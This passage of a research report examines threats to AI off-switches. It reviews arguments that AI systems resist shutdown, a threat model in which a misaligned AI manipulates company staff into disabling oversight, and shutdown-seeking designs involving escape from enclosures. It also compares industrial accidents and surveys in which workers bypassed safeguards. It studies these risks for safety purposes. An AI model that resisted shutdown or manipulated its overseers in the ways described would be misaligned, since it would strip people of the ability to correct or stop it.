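Thorstad thinks there is only a weak case that this is likely. The best-known argument for it, instrumental convergence, is that staying in operation helps with so many goals that most machines will pursue it. Thorstad replies that a machine may have several goals at once, and that respect for human wishes could outweigh the benefit of staying on. His main concern is existential catastrophe, which would badly set back most goals. He also finds the tests of existing models too limited to support strong conclusions.

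Thorstad objects to Thornley's argument with the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what a machine prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is new information, since it suggests that carrying on might do serious harm, and a machine that cared at all about human wishes would take it into account. Creating a machine that always does what people want may well be hard, but Thorstad thinks this is far from showing that a machine would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster.

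The reply is persuasive for a machine that has already been asked to shut down, but most work on a shutdown mechanism happens before any such request. People test, bypass and reset the mechanism during long periods of normal operation, when the preferences that Thornley describes still apply. A machine that respected its developers' wishes would presumably also know that they wanted the switch to work. The dispute therefore depends on whether training can reliably instil that respect, and a hardware off-switch exists for the case in which it has not. Thorstad also excludes manipulation and the repair of safety measures from his discussion, and a machine could weaken a switch without causing the kind of catastrophe that concerns him.

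Thorstad's objection to a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár is stronger. They assumed that a machine is equally likely to have learned any set of values that would have produced the best behaviour in training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those sets of values favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that machines generalise from experience. For example, a machine that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

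*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It argues that the proof does not show that agents would pursue their goals catastrophically, that feasible technical measures could remove the threat, and that a result about most possible rearrangements of a machine's values reveals little about how a particular machine will behave. The first objection matters less for an off-switch, where avoiding shutdown is itself the problem. The third applies to all the theorems, because they derive behaviour from assumed preferences and cannot establish which preferences a trained model has.

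### From motive to manipulation

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, apply this theory to the staff of AI companies. They argue for three claims, each of which needs separate support: that a misaligned system used inside such a company would be likely to try to manipulate employees, that it would probably succeed unless the company had defences designed to stop manipulation, and that the result could be catastrophic.

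For the first, they point to the incentives described above, the number of employees who deal with the system every day, and tests in which models deceived or threatened people in simulated settings. The argument assumes a system that is already misaligned, so it includes no estimate of how often a company would have one. A system with a motive to avoid shutdown might not need people if it could disable a software control directly. A switch with no data connection removes that option, which makes influencing the staff relatively more attractive.

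The second step is the weakest. Dassanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which models matched or beat people at persuasion, and signs that larger models persuade better. They also mention commercial pressure, which can make a risky shortcut look reasonable. But they conceded in 2025 that models at the time probably could not sustain a real-world manipulation campaign, and that nobody had tested a model's ability to manipulate people in pursuit of a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight. Changing a stranger's opinion is also a different task from getting a trained technician to break a procedure that colleagues may check. However, the Rotterdam operators routinely bypassed their furnace trip without any persuasion, so the required change in behaviour may sometimes be small.

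In the third step, the manipulation of staff leads to a loss of control, and then to an AI that copies itself, gathers resources and does large-scale harm. Each stage is possible, but the harm requires all of them. Weakening a switch does no damage by itself, just as a bypassed trip does none until the flow stops. But the comparison with industry may understate the danger, because a misaligned AI, unlike a furnace, might time its failures to coincide with a bypass. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that the possible harm is so great that even modest probabilities deserve attention. That is a good reason to study the risk, but it does not show that the first two steps are likely.

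### When nobody needs persuading

People may also fail to stop a dangerous AI that has not tried to influence them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that a machine that always lets people turn it off is safe only if they correctly judge when to do so and then act on that judgement. They may find the system hard to assess, or be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. A machine that does its job well can therefore lower q in the earlier formula without trying to.

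Conitzer proposes taking the decision away from people in the most dangerous cases by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI would sit inside a weak enclosure within a much stronger one, with an off-button between the two. An AI too limited to escape the inner enclosure would do its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would break out and shut itself down by pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had proposed a similar design in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They acknowledge the objection from Soares and colleagues that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but consider the objection less serious than it looks, partly because an AI with access to its own off-button can press it without manipulating anyone.

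Conitzer acknowledges the mechanism's weaknesses. The designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and make sure each one opened the inner enclosure. If they missed one, an AI that could not reach the button might still manipulate people through the text channel it uses for its work. Even if the mechanism worked, the AI's owners might strengthen the inner enclosure and switch the AI back on without finding out how it had escaped, much as an impatient operator resets a trip without looking for the cause.

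## Accidents and attacks in which a shutdown was weakened

Accident investigators have described several cases in which staff overrode, neglected or misunderstood a safeguard, usually while trying to keep equipment running or restart it. Few of the staff meant harm. The reports are useful here because they often record what people believed at the time, and anyone trying to influence a maintainer has to change or exploit what the maintainer believes.

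### The Sterigenics explosion

Sterigenics sterilises syringes, catheters and other medical products for their manufacturers. At its plant in Ontario, California, workers loaded the products into large steel chambers, and a computer ran each cycle. The computer filled the chamber with ethylene oxide, a gas that kills microbes but is also toxic and explosive. A pump then drew out part of the gas, and "gas washes" removed most of the rest by repeatedly filling the chamber with nitrogen or air and emptying it. An operator opened the door a few inches only after these washes, which also opened a duct at the back. The duct carried the last traces of gas to a pollution-control device with an open flame, which the plant used to meet California's air-quality rules.

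The gas washes were therefore the main protection against sending an explosive mixture to a flame. Operators could abort a cycle by pressing a button, and the computer would then carry out the washes. Any other change to the sequence required a manager's password. Someone with the password could also override the interlocks that kept the door shut. No instrument measured how much gas was left in the chamber, so staff who departed from the normal sequence could not tell whether the chamber was safe to open.

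According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), at about 1:30 a.m. on 19 August 2004 the computer reported that gas had failed to enter Chamber 7. The night operators could not find a fault, so they aborted the cycle, as company rules required, and left the emptied chamber for the maintenance crew. In the morning the maintenance supervisor gave the job to two technicians. They ran a series of tests, including a short cycle with about 4 pounds of gas, and everything worked. Before returning the chamber to production, they ran a final calibration cycle with 125 pounds.

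The gas went in normally. The technicians wanted to get the chamber back into use quickly, so they asked the supervisor whether they could skip the washes. They thought the washes were there to remove gas that the products had absorbed, and this chamber had no products in it. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password. That technician entered the command and opened the door minutes later.

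Their conclusion followed from a false belief. The first evacuation removes only 55 to 60% of the gas, whether or not the chamber holds products. Removing 60% of 125 pounds leaves 50 pounds, which is roughly what the investigators think remained. They put its concentration at about 18%, and ethylene oxide can burn in air at 2.6%. Gas alarms went off near the door, but there was no time to put out the flame, which ignited the gas and travelled back along the duct to the chamber.

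The explosion tore off both chamber doors, each estimated to weigh at least 4,000 pounds, and threw one of them about 75 feet. Flying glass cut four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked around the chambers, but by chance nobody was there. The damage disrupted the plant for nine months.

The supervisor's mistake was common at the plant. Of the ten employees the investigators interviewed, only the managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber still needed the washes. The supervisor had a password because his maintenance work required one, and senior managers assumed that he knew enough to use it unsupervised. The company's training materials warned repeatedly that skipping washes could cause an explosion. In 1997 a trainer from head office told operators that the washes were always necessary, but did not mention empty chambers. The supervisor joined later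 and never had that training, and the plant had no job-specific training for maintenance staff.

The technicians asked for permission and the supervisor considered their argument, but his review added little safety because he shared their misconception. If two people each make a certain mistake one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If they have picked up the same false belief from the same workplace, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second person adds no protection.

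The company's hazard studies had a similar flaw. In 1993, before the plant opened, its first owner studied what would happen if a door opened with gas inside and recorded the consequence as "no effect", reasoning that the automatic controls would prevent harm. The study did not allow for someone overriding those controls.

The owner had another warning in 1997, when an operator at its plant in Vernon, also near Los Angeles, opened the wrong chamber and caused an explosion. The company's report on that accident called for more interlocks and for gas monitoring at all its plants. Officials decided that the same accident could not happen at Ontario, where automation kept the doors shut during a cycle. A 2001 review found that a catastrophic explosion was possible at Ontario, but recommended only that the plant look into equipment to limit the damage. The plant had not installed any such equipment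 by 2004.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board named two root causes: the plant's engineering controls did not keep explosive gas away from the flame, and its employees did not understand the hazard. Sterigenics had already fitted some of its sterilisers, but not Chamber 7, with a device that could detect whether the gas inside was explosive.

### The restart at Rotterdam

Operators at the Esso refinery in Rotterdam habitually bypassed the furnace's low-flow trip by hand. AIChE attributes this habit to impatience with the five-minute limit on the timed bypass, but that impatience does not fully explain what happened on the night of the fire.

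*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) traces the events to a short circuit at about 7:30 p.m. on 21 August 2017, which stopped a compressor and upset a boiler shared by the unit's six furnaces. Soon after, a trip shut down all six furnaces. The control-room operator and the shift leader decided to restart them while they were still hot. During the restart, the pump that moved liquid through one of the furnaces failed. A standby pump should have taken over, but it was out of service for maintenance, and the control-room operator did not know that.

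The low-flow trip detected that no liquid was moving and prevented the furnace from restarting. Staff overrode the trip at a local panel, the control-room operator acknowledged the override, and the burners came back on at about 8:30 p.m. The fire broke out at 9:22 p.m. If the operators had used the timed bypass, which would have ended after five minutes of low flow, the trip would probably have cut off the gas more than 45 minutes before the fire.

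The operators assumed the flow meters were faulty, according to Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019), a consultants' commentary that draws on the company's public report. This may be why they did not look for the cause of the trip. They were also receiving about 250 alarms every ten minutes, sometimes including more than 60 of the highest priority. Earlier false readings might explain why they distrusted the meters, but the consultants could not establish whether there had been any.

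The consultants also point out that following the refinery's procedures would have led directly to shutting down the unit. They suggest that the cost of a shutdown, and operators' pride in keeping a plant running, may have influenced the decision to restart. This is informed speculation, because the consultants did not take part in the investigation and the public reports did not examine the operators' behaviour.

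The Openbaar Ministerie held Esso responsible for restarting the furnace before fixing the pump and for using bypasses that its procedures did not allow. The company's environmental permit required staff to follow those procedures. Marsh lists further causes, including the poorly prioritised alarms, inadequate emergency procedures, and the lack of a formal risk assessment before the override.

### The level switch at Buncefield

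Unlike the Rotterdam operators, who knew they had taken the trip out of service, the staff at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, did not know that one of their shutdowns was disabled.

Tank 912 at the depot had a gauge that showed the fuel level and set off alarms as the tank filled. It also had a separate high-level switch, which was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines. In July 2004, the contractor Motherwell Control Systems installed a new switch made by TAV Engineering. TAV had designed the switch so that people could test it, but it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position between tests. TAV did not make this clear to Motherwell, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off.

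As a result, the routine tests left the switch unable to work, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority, Britain's safety and environmental regulators. Tests meant to reveal hidden faults had created one, and their apparent success gave people a false sense of security.

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into the tank through a pipeline. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The alarms depended on the same reading, so they did not sound as the level rose. The disabled switch did not respond either, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the top. A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6 a.m., by which time more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire burned for five days and was the largest Britain had seen in peacetime.

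The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors or contractors got it moving again each time, but nobody properly identified the cause, and the supervisors did not always log the fault. Managers had also let the depot keep using tanks without a working high-level switch. The previous switch on Tank 912 had been out of order for about three months before it was replaced, and another busy petrol tank had gone without one for at least nine months.

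The supervisors' computer screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell's staff never tested the button. Without the high-level switch, the only ways to stop two of the three incoming pipelines in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or to use a call point on a neighbouring site.

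Workload made all of this worse. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because it would have cost them overtime pay. Staff understood that two of the pipelines had priority, because slowing them might bring a financial penalty. Shortly before the explosion, the operations manager offered to resign over the pressure.

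One supervisor asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Supervisors also kept an alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind themselves when a tank was nearly full. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, calls the clock "a cry for help" and argues that the staff trusted neither the gauges nor the switches, even though the switches passed maintenance tests. The Competent Authority found that people on the site did not know how unreliable the equipment was. Both accounts could be right, since people can distrust a device without knowing what is wrong with it or having a record of faults to show their managers.

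The regulators put most of the blame on management. Auditors had checked that the depot had a safety system, but not whether anyone followed it. At the sentencing in 2010, the judge blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach", and said cost-cutting had not been a major part of the prosecution's case. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The court fined Total, which ran the site, £2.6 million, including a penalty for pollution, and fined Motherwell £1,000.

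### The irradiator in San Salvador

A factory near San Salvador, El Salvador, sterilised medical products with radiation from a rack of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal. When people needed to enter the irradiation room, the machine lowered the rack into a deep pool of water, which blocked the radiation. Interlocks were supposed to keep the door locked unless the rack was down and the radiation level in the room was normal.

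By 1989 the people running the machine no longer understood these protections, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* (1990). The supplier had trained three operators when it installed the machine, but all three left after the factory changed owners in 1975. Their successors learned the job by word of mouth and had only an inaccurate, incomplete translation of the manual. El Salvador had no radiation regulator. A civil war began in 1979, and in 1981 a representative of the supplier who flew in to arrange for fresh cobalt turned back at the airport because of the fighting.

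The safeguards had deteriorated along with the staff's knowledge. The radiation monitor in the room had failed more than five years earlier, and staff had removed it without replacing it. Bypassing the door interlock had become routine. Because power cuts were frequent, staff had also changed one of the start-up safeguards to restart the machine faster. The owner never fitted the metal shroud that the supplier had recommended to keep the rack from jamming, because it was expensive and would have lengthened each treatment.

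At about 2 a.m. on 5 February 1989, the rack jammed outside the pool. The operator on duty had been running the machine for about five months and was known for taking the initiative in solving its frequent problems. After trying several of the usual remedies, he got the door open, switched off the power and went in. Cobalt-60 emits radiation with or without electricity, but he seems to have believed that the radiation would stop once the power was off, as it does with an X-ray machine.

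The operator could not free the rack alone, so he fetched two men from another department who had no experience with the machine. They asked whether it was dangerous, and he assured them it was not because the machine was off. The three men freed the rack and lowered it into the water. As they left, one of the helpers noticed a portable radiation monitor and asked what it was for. The operator replied that it measured radiation but they had not needed it. Within minutes he began to vomit.

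Two of the men later needed amputations. The operator, who had received the largest dose, died six and a half months after the accident. The managers did not realise how serious the accident was and kept the machine running for the rest of the week. The rack was probably damaged that night, and radioactive rods fell out of it later in the week. Tests indicated that four more workers had received doses above the accepted limits.

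A personal assurance led other people into danger more directly in this accident than in any of the others. The operator was sincere, and his helpers had good reason to trust him because he ran the machine and was going into the room with them. His assurance resembles honest but mistaken advice from an AI system, except that an AI system does not share the physical risk and so cannot show its sincerity in the same way.

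Formal authority does not guarantee better judgement. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch centre that documents nuclear incidents, describes an event at another irradiator, where interlocks had blocked access to the room while an operator was trying to repair a faulty switch. A deputy radiation safety officer authorised the operator to defeat the interlocks and go in.

### A manual rescue at Salem

People can also rescue a failed shutdown. At the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey, electricity held the reactor's control rods out of the core. In an emergency, two circuit breakers were supposed to open and cut the power, so that the rods would drop in and stop the reaction. This design was fail-safe if the power failed, but while the power was on, a breaker still had to open.

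On 22 and 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but neither breaker opened. Both times the operators shut the reactor down by hand. *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attributes the failures to improper maintenance and excessive wear of the parts that should have opened the breakers. The NRC concluded that neither event had seriously threatened the public, because the operators saw that a shutdown was needed and acted. If the reactor had been at full power and they had not acted promptly, the pressure in its cooling system would have risen considerably above normal.

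The operators' manual shutdown on 22 February also hid the problem, because it came at almost the same moment as the automatic signal and so it was not obvious that the breakers had failed to respond. The plant restarted with the same fault. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report*, the operators stepped in about 30 seconds after the signal on 25 February, and people realised only then that the automatic trip on 22 February had failed too. The report lists reviews after trips and tests after maintenance among the management issues that needed attention.

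Staff had serviced the breakers only the month before, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart SER*, an evaluation of whether the reactor could safely restart. The second breaker should have protected the plant if the first failed, but the same poor maintenance had affected both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. An NRC record shows that when a task force from the agency proposed adding a second, different kind of shutdown system to reactors of this make, W. Kerr asked at a meeting with its members how that fit a problem of poor maintenance and management. The question also applies to AI hardware, because a second off-switch adds less protection if the same badly managed team maintains both.

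### Two deliberate attacks

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia and planted malicious software, now known as Triton, in its safety instrumented system. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, the US Justice Department accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of taking part. Prosecutors allege that the software was meant to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, so the safety system shut the refinery down twice.

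The staff had left the safety controllers in a setting that allowed reprogramming. They did not intend to help the attackers, and no public evidence suggests that anyone talked them into it. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, has said publicly that the first shutdown, in June, looked like an equipment fault. The safety system had failed safe, but the people who reset it did not find out why it had tripped. The refinery went back into service, and the attackers kept their access until a second shutdown in August led to their discovery.

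In a second attack, by the victim's account, help-desk staff gave the attackers access. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued the contractor that ran its help desk, Cognizant, in July 2025. According to the complaint, which quotes recordings of the calls, someone posing as a Clorox employee telephoned the help desk in August 2023, and its agents changed passwords and reset the additional login checks without confirming who was calling. The attackers used this access to get into Clorox's network. Clorox took systems offline, and production suffered. The company puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and blamed Clorox's own security.

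Maintainers use passwords and login checks to reach the systems that control a shutdown, so the Clorox attack is relevant even though it did not involve a safeguard on a machine. A help desk that can restore access for a genuine maintainer can also give it to an impostor. The help desk agents did not need to know anything about the equipment, or to believe they were making a decision about safety.

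### Belief, pressure, authority and missing checks

| Case | What staff believed | Pressure on them | Who allowed it | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterigenics | An empty chamber needs no gas washes | Eagerness to resume production | A supervisor with a password | A measurement of the gas |
| Rotterdam | The flow meters were faulty | Restarting six furnaces amid a flood of alarms | Shift staff, outside the approval procedure | A search for the cause of the trip |
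| Buncefield | The padlock only prevented tampering | Long hours and growing deliveries | Nobody made a decision to disable the switch | Proof that the switch still worked after a test |
| San Salvador | Radiation stops when the power is off | Frequent breakdowns and power cuts | The operator on duty | A radiation reading |
| Salem | Apparently, that the serviced breakers would work | None described by the NRC | Managers who accepted poor maintenance | A proper review after the first trip |
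| Triton | The first shutdown was an equipment fault | Not publicly documented | Nobody at the refinery | A search for the cause that considered an attack |
| Clorox (alleged) | Apparently, that the caller was an employee | Routine requests for help | Help-desk agents | Proof of the caller's identity |

In most of these cases, people did not think they were giving up protection that mattered. The Sterigenics technicians thought the washes had no purpose in an empty chamber, and the operator in San Salvador thought he had already removed the danger. An outsider who wanted a safeguard weakened would therefore not always have to overcome a maintainer's caution, and at Sterigenics would only have had to agree with the staff that the washes could be skipped.

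A simple measurement could have corrected the false belief at Sterigenics or in San Salvador. The Rotterdam operators had a correct measurement but did not believe it. An instrument helps only if people trust it more than their own explanation of what is happening, and a few plausible false alarms can destroy that trust.

The pressure mostly came from the work itself. Staff at Sterigenics wanted to get a chamber back into production, and staff at Rotterdam wanted to keep a unit running, both of which are ordinary parts of doing the job well. Investigators did not find that a manager had ordered anyone to skip the gas washes or override the trip. The San Salvador operator was well regarded for his willingness to solve problems on his own, which later led him into the room.

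Approval failed in different ways. At Sterigenics, the person with the authority to approve an override did not know enough to judge it. At Rotterdam, staff had become used to working around the approval procedure. At Buncefield, nobody realised that leaving off a padlock would disable a shutdown, so nobody sought approval, and a rule requiring authorisation for every bypass would not have caught the fault.

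Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. In the industrial accidents, by contrast, the equipment for a stop was usually there, but people had disabled it or didn't know how to keep it working. An AI developer could lack the authority or some of the equipment for a stop, and also fail to keep the equipment it has in working order.

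The hazard would also be harder to detect. A technician can use a gas sensor or a radiation monitor to check fairly directly whether it is safe to proceed, but no comparable instrument shows whether an AI system is misaligned. A maintainer who bypassed its off-switch for a repair might never learn whether the bypass had been dangerous.

### Why accident reports cannot give rates

Investigators tend to examine serious events. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the Sterigenics explosion because it could have killed people if anyone had been near the chambers. If the technicians had skipped the washes in a cycle that used too little gas to explode, there would have been no federal investigation, and probably no public record.

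This makes it impossible to work out from such reports how often people weaken safeguards, or how often doing so ends in disaster. If a furnace can catch fire only when its trip is bypassed, every report on a fire there will describe a bypass, whether operators use one at every second restart or once in ten thousand. To tell these situations apart, a researcher would need to count the restarts that ended safely, which accident reports leave out. Surveys of workers give a better idea of how common bypassing is.

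Successful rescues are also easy to miss. The first failure at Salem was discovered only because a second one followed three days later. Staff elsewhere may often restore a disabled safeguard, or refuse a request to override one, without anyone writing a report. A collection of accidents therefore makes maintainers look less reliable than they are.

Hindsight is a further problem, because the investigators knew the outcomes and could pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that did not. The Rotterdam operators had to do this while receiving an alarm every two or three seconds. The evidence about the two attacks is weaker still, because much of it comes from parties to legal cases. The Justice Department's charges are allegations, and Cognizant disputes Clorox's account.

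None of these cases involved an AI system persuading anyone. The false beliefs behind the accidents came from poor training, missing information and reasonable-sounding guesses. One person's false statement clearly led others to act only in San Salvador and in the Clorox attack. The cases show that competent people will sometimes disable a shutdown because they believe something plausible but false. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they would accept such a false claim from a machine.

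## How often workers disable safeguards, and why

Surveys can give some idea of how often workers disable safeguards, which accident reports cannot. Germany's public accident insurers have carried out two such surveys. Both asked safety specialists for their impressions, so the results are informed estimates, not counts.

### The estimate of 2006

For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about a thousand workplace safety experts on how common tampering was, and used a second questionnaire to record the details of about 200 individual machines. The experts estimated that workers had disabled 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily, according to Haghighi's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (2020).

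The 200 machines could not confirm the experts' one-third estimate, because they entered the study through known cases of tampering. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, from the insurers' umbrella body DGUV, explains that labour inspectors filled in the second questionnaire when they discovered a case or someone pointed one out. Such a sample cannot show how common tampering is. Later accounts tend to leave this out. AIChE's *Safety Minute*, for example, mentions the machines and the experts together and then presents the one-third figure as a result, without saying that it was the experts' opinion.

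Tampering involved a movable guard with a switch or lock in 54% of cases and a fixed mechanical guard in 35%, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020). Half of the machines carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets European requirements. *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety standards newsletter KANBrief, adds that people tamper with recent machines on a large scale, even when the machine has a safe way of doing the job, usually because the safe way restricts their view or slows them down.

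### The follow-up of 2020–2022

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the insurers' research institute repeated the exercise with 839 people and 16 questions. Just under 70% of the respondents were safety professionals, and 71% had more than ten years' experience. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew. On 17.2% this was temporary, with workers restoring the safeguard after a particular task, and on the other 10% it was permanent.

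Permanently defeated safeguards leave machines unprotected for far more of the time than temporarily defeated ones. If each temporary case lasted for 5% of working hours, about 10.9% of machines would lack a safeguard at a random moment, and temporary cases would account for less than one percentage point of that. A temporary case can also become permanent because, as DGUV notes elsewhere, people do not necessarily undo a change they made for a rare task.

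The estimates varied a good deal between groups:

| Companies | Machines with defeated safeguards | Permanently defeated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.2% | 10% |
| Wood and metal | 39.6% | – |
| Energy, textiles, electrical and media | 23.6% | – |
| Raw materials and chemicals | 22.4% | – |
| Fewer than 50 employees | 37.1% | – |
| 250 employees or more | 23.1% | – |
| Superiors tolerate defeating | 33% | 10.9% |
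| Superiors do not tolerate it | 22.9% | 5.7% |

The two surveys cannot show a trend in either direction, because the 2006 study counted safeguards and the later one counted machines. If a machine has three safeguards and workers defeat each of them independently with a probability of 15%, then 39% of such machines will have at least one defeated safeguard. The 37% figure also covers only metalworking, so the later estimate of 39.6% for wood and metal companies is a closer match than 27.2%. Still, 57.3% of the respondents believed that defeating had declined over the previous decade.

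Respondents most often said that people defeated safeguards during troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). All three jobs require people to watch the machine move or control it precisely, and the guard gets in their way if the manufacturer has not provided a safe way to do this. While 45.4% of respondents said that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV explains that workers generally find these devices less of a hindrance.

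Half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 16.9% could definitely say there had been none. About a fifth (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, most often during installation, test runs or commissioning. Several reported that the manufacturer's fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had come with parts for doing so. A quarter knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, and roughly another quarter knew of a near miss.

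As at Rotterdam, it can be unclear whether a worker has permission to bypass a safeguard. If a supervisor knows about the bypass and says nothing, the worker has no formal permission but may reasonably think the supervisor has agreed.

### Whether tolerance is the cause

Respondents whose superiors tolerated the defeating of safeguards estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% among other respondents. They also reported accidents about twice as often (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence on how often workers defeat safeguards. That may be true, but the survey could have produced the same gap even if managers had no such influence.

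Each respondent reported both how many machines had defeated safeguards and whether superiors knew. Someone who watches the shop floor closely, or is more candid, will tend to report more defeated machines and more superiors who knew about them. Widespread defeating could also lead to more managers knowing, rather than the reverse. Suppose a manager has a one in twenty chance of noticing any given defeated machine and no effect on what workers do. In a plant with ten such machines, the manager will know of at least one with a probability of 40%. With twenty machines, the probability rises to 64%. Respondents at plants with more defeating would then be more likely to report that a manager knew.

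Company size can explain only a little of the reported ten-point gap in affected machines between workplaces that tolerate defeating and those that don't. Small firms reported both more tolerance (59.1%, against 45% in large firms) and more defeating. But if size alone determined how many machines were affected, small firms' larger share of the tolerant group would create a gap of only about one percentage point. This estimate leaves out medium-sized firms and counts everyone who didn't confirm tolerance as working without it. The breakdown by size also contains an error. According to DGUV, every respondent who found defeating at least sometimes acceptable, 18.6% of the total, came from a small firm, yet small firms supplied only 14% of the respondents.

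A much better test would follow the same plants before and after a change of management, with inspectors counting the machines that have defeated safeguards. Until someone does that, the ten points are best read as a sign that tolerance and defeating occur together.

### The reasons workers give

*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974), a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), draws on what researchers heard from people who work with computer-controlled machine tools. These tools cut and shape parts by following a program. In the small and medium-sized firms studied, operators, supervisors and managers all regarded defeating an interlock as normal. HSE warns that the project was small and that its findings may not hold for the rest of British engineering.

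The researchers sorted the influences on operators into three sets. Predisposing influences are what people bring to the job, such as beliefs and experience. Procter reports in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* that some operators thought they could work safely without guards because they knew the hazards and kept their distance. They considered warning signs useful only for apprentices. A few people thought the guards were there to protect the machine's designer, who needed to claim compliance with the rules.

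Enabling influences, which are those in the machine and the workplace, came up most often. Operators complained that they could not see the work through the guard, especially when trying out a new program, and that flying metal chips soon marked the clear panels. Some workpieces were too large or awkward to fit behind the guard. Haghighi reports that on certain machines, stopping to clear the chips sent the program back to its beginning, so operators who respected the interlock lost the work already done.

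The third set, reinforcing influences, consists of the consequences of defeating a safeguard. A worker who defeats an interlock may finish sooner and earn a performance bonus, while a supervisor who ignores it removes the penalty. The three sets can act together. A guard that gets in the way of the work gives a worker the first reason to defeat it, and each shift that then passes without incident makes doing so seem safe.

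Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial interest in the view that better guards are the answer, but the wider literature also supports this view. In 2019 Haghighi, Yuvin Chinniah and Sabrina Jocelyn reviewed 24 publications and found 72 incentives to bypass safeguards, mentioned 168 times in all. The most common, with 13 mentions, was that people could not do a job such as adjustment, repair or fault-finding with the safeguard in place. Poor visibility had 11 mentions and unreliable safeguards had seven. Interference with work, the wish to work faster, and managers who ordered, encouraged or ignored the practice had six each.

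When the reviewers grouped the 72 incentives, productivity and the design of the machine or safeguard accounted for 17 each, ergonomics for 14, and individual behaviour and company climate for 12 each. They took this as evidence that the failings of individual operators don't fully explain why safeguards are defeated. But a count of mentions measures how often publications discuss a motive, not how many workers have it. The review also counts some evidence twice, because at least one of the publications summarises the 2006 German study, which the review counts separately. The reviewers singled out the 16 leading incentives using the rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of a problem, but those 16 account for about 55% of the mentions.

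A Swiss survey put figures on the motives themselves. The accident insurer Suva approached 300 companies in 2007, and 37% of those that responded admitted having deactivated protective devices. Haghighi gives the reasons:

- saving time, 22.8%
- an unsuitable machine, 15.4%
- poor ergonomics, 15.4%
- convenience, 13.4%
- ignorance or underestimation of the risk, 11.4%
- habit, 8.7%
- not knowing, 6.7%
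- tolerance or orders from above, 6%

The first four all concern getting the work done more easily, and they make up two-thirds of the total. The false beliefs that were prominent in the accidents at Sterigenics and San Salvador account for a much smaller share. Investigators may see these beliefs more often because a worker who understands the hazard can take some precautions after defeating a safeguard, while one who misunderstands it takes none.

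### What inspectors find

Field inspections avoid some of the weaknesses of opinion surveys. For *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016), insurance consultants inspected 12 randomly chosen machines at each of 160 small US metalworking firms. At the start of the study, the machines had 67% of the guards they should have had at the point where the tool meets the work. Only 8% of the required items for lockout, the procedure for isolating a machine's power before repairs, were in place. The firms had agreed to take part, so the average firm may have been worse.

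The consultants recorded whether a guard was present but not why it was missing, and some owners may never have fitted one. So although the 33% absence rate is similar to the German estimates, it measures something different. In a more relevant earlier study by Parker's group, inspectors saw bypassed safeguards in 19% of 40 Minnesota metalworking firms, according to Haghighi. That figure is a share of firms rather than of safeguards, and an inspector who visits for a day will miss any bypassed safeguard that workers have restored for the visit.

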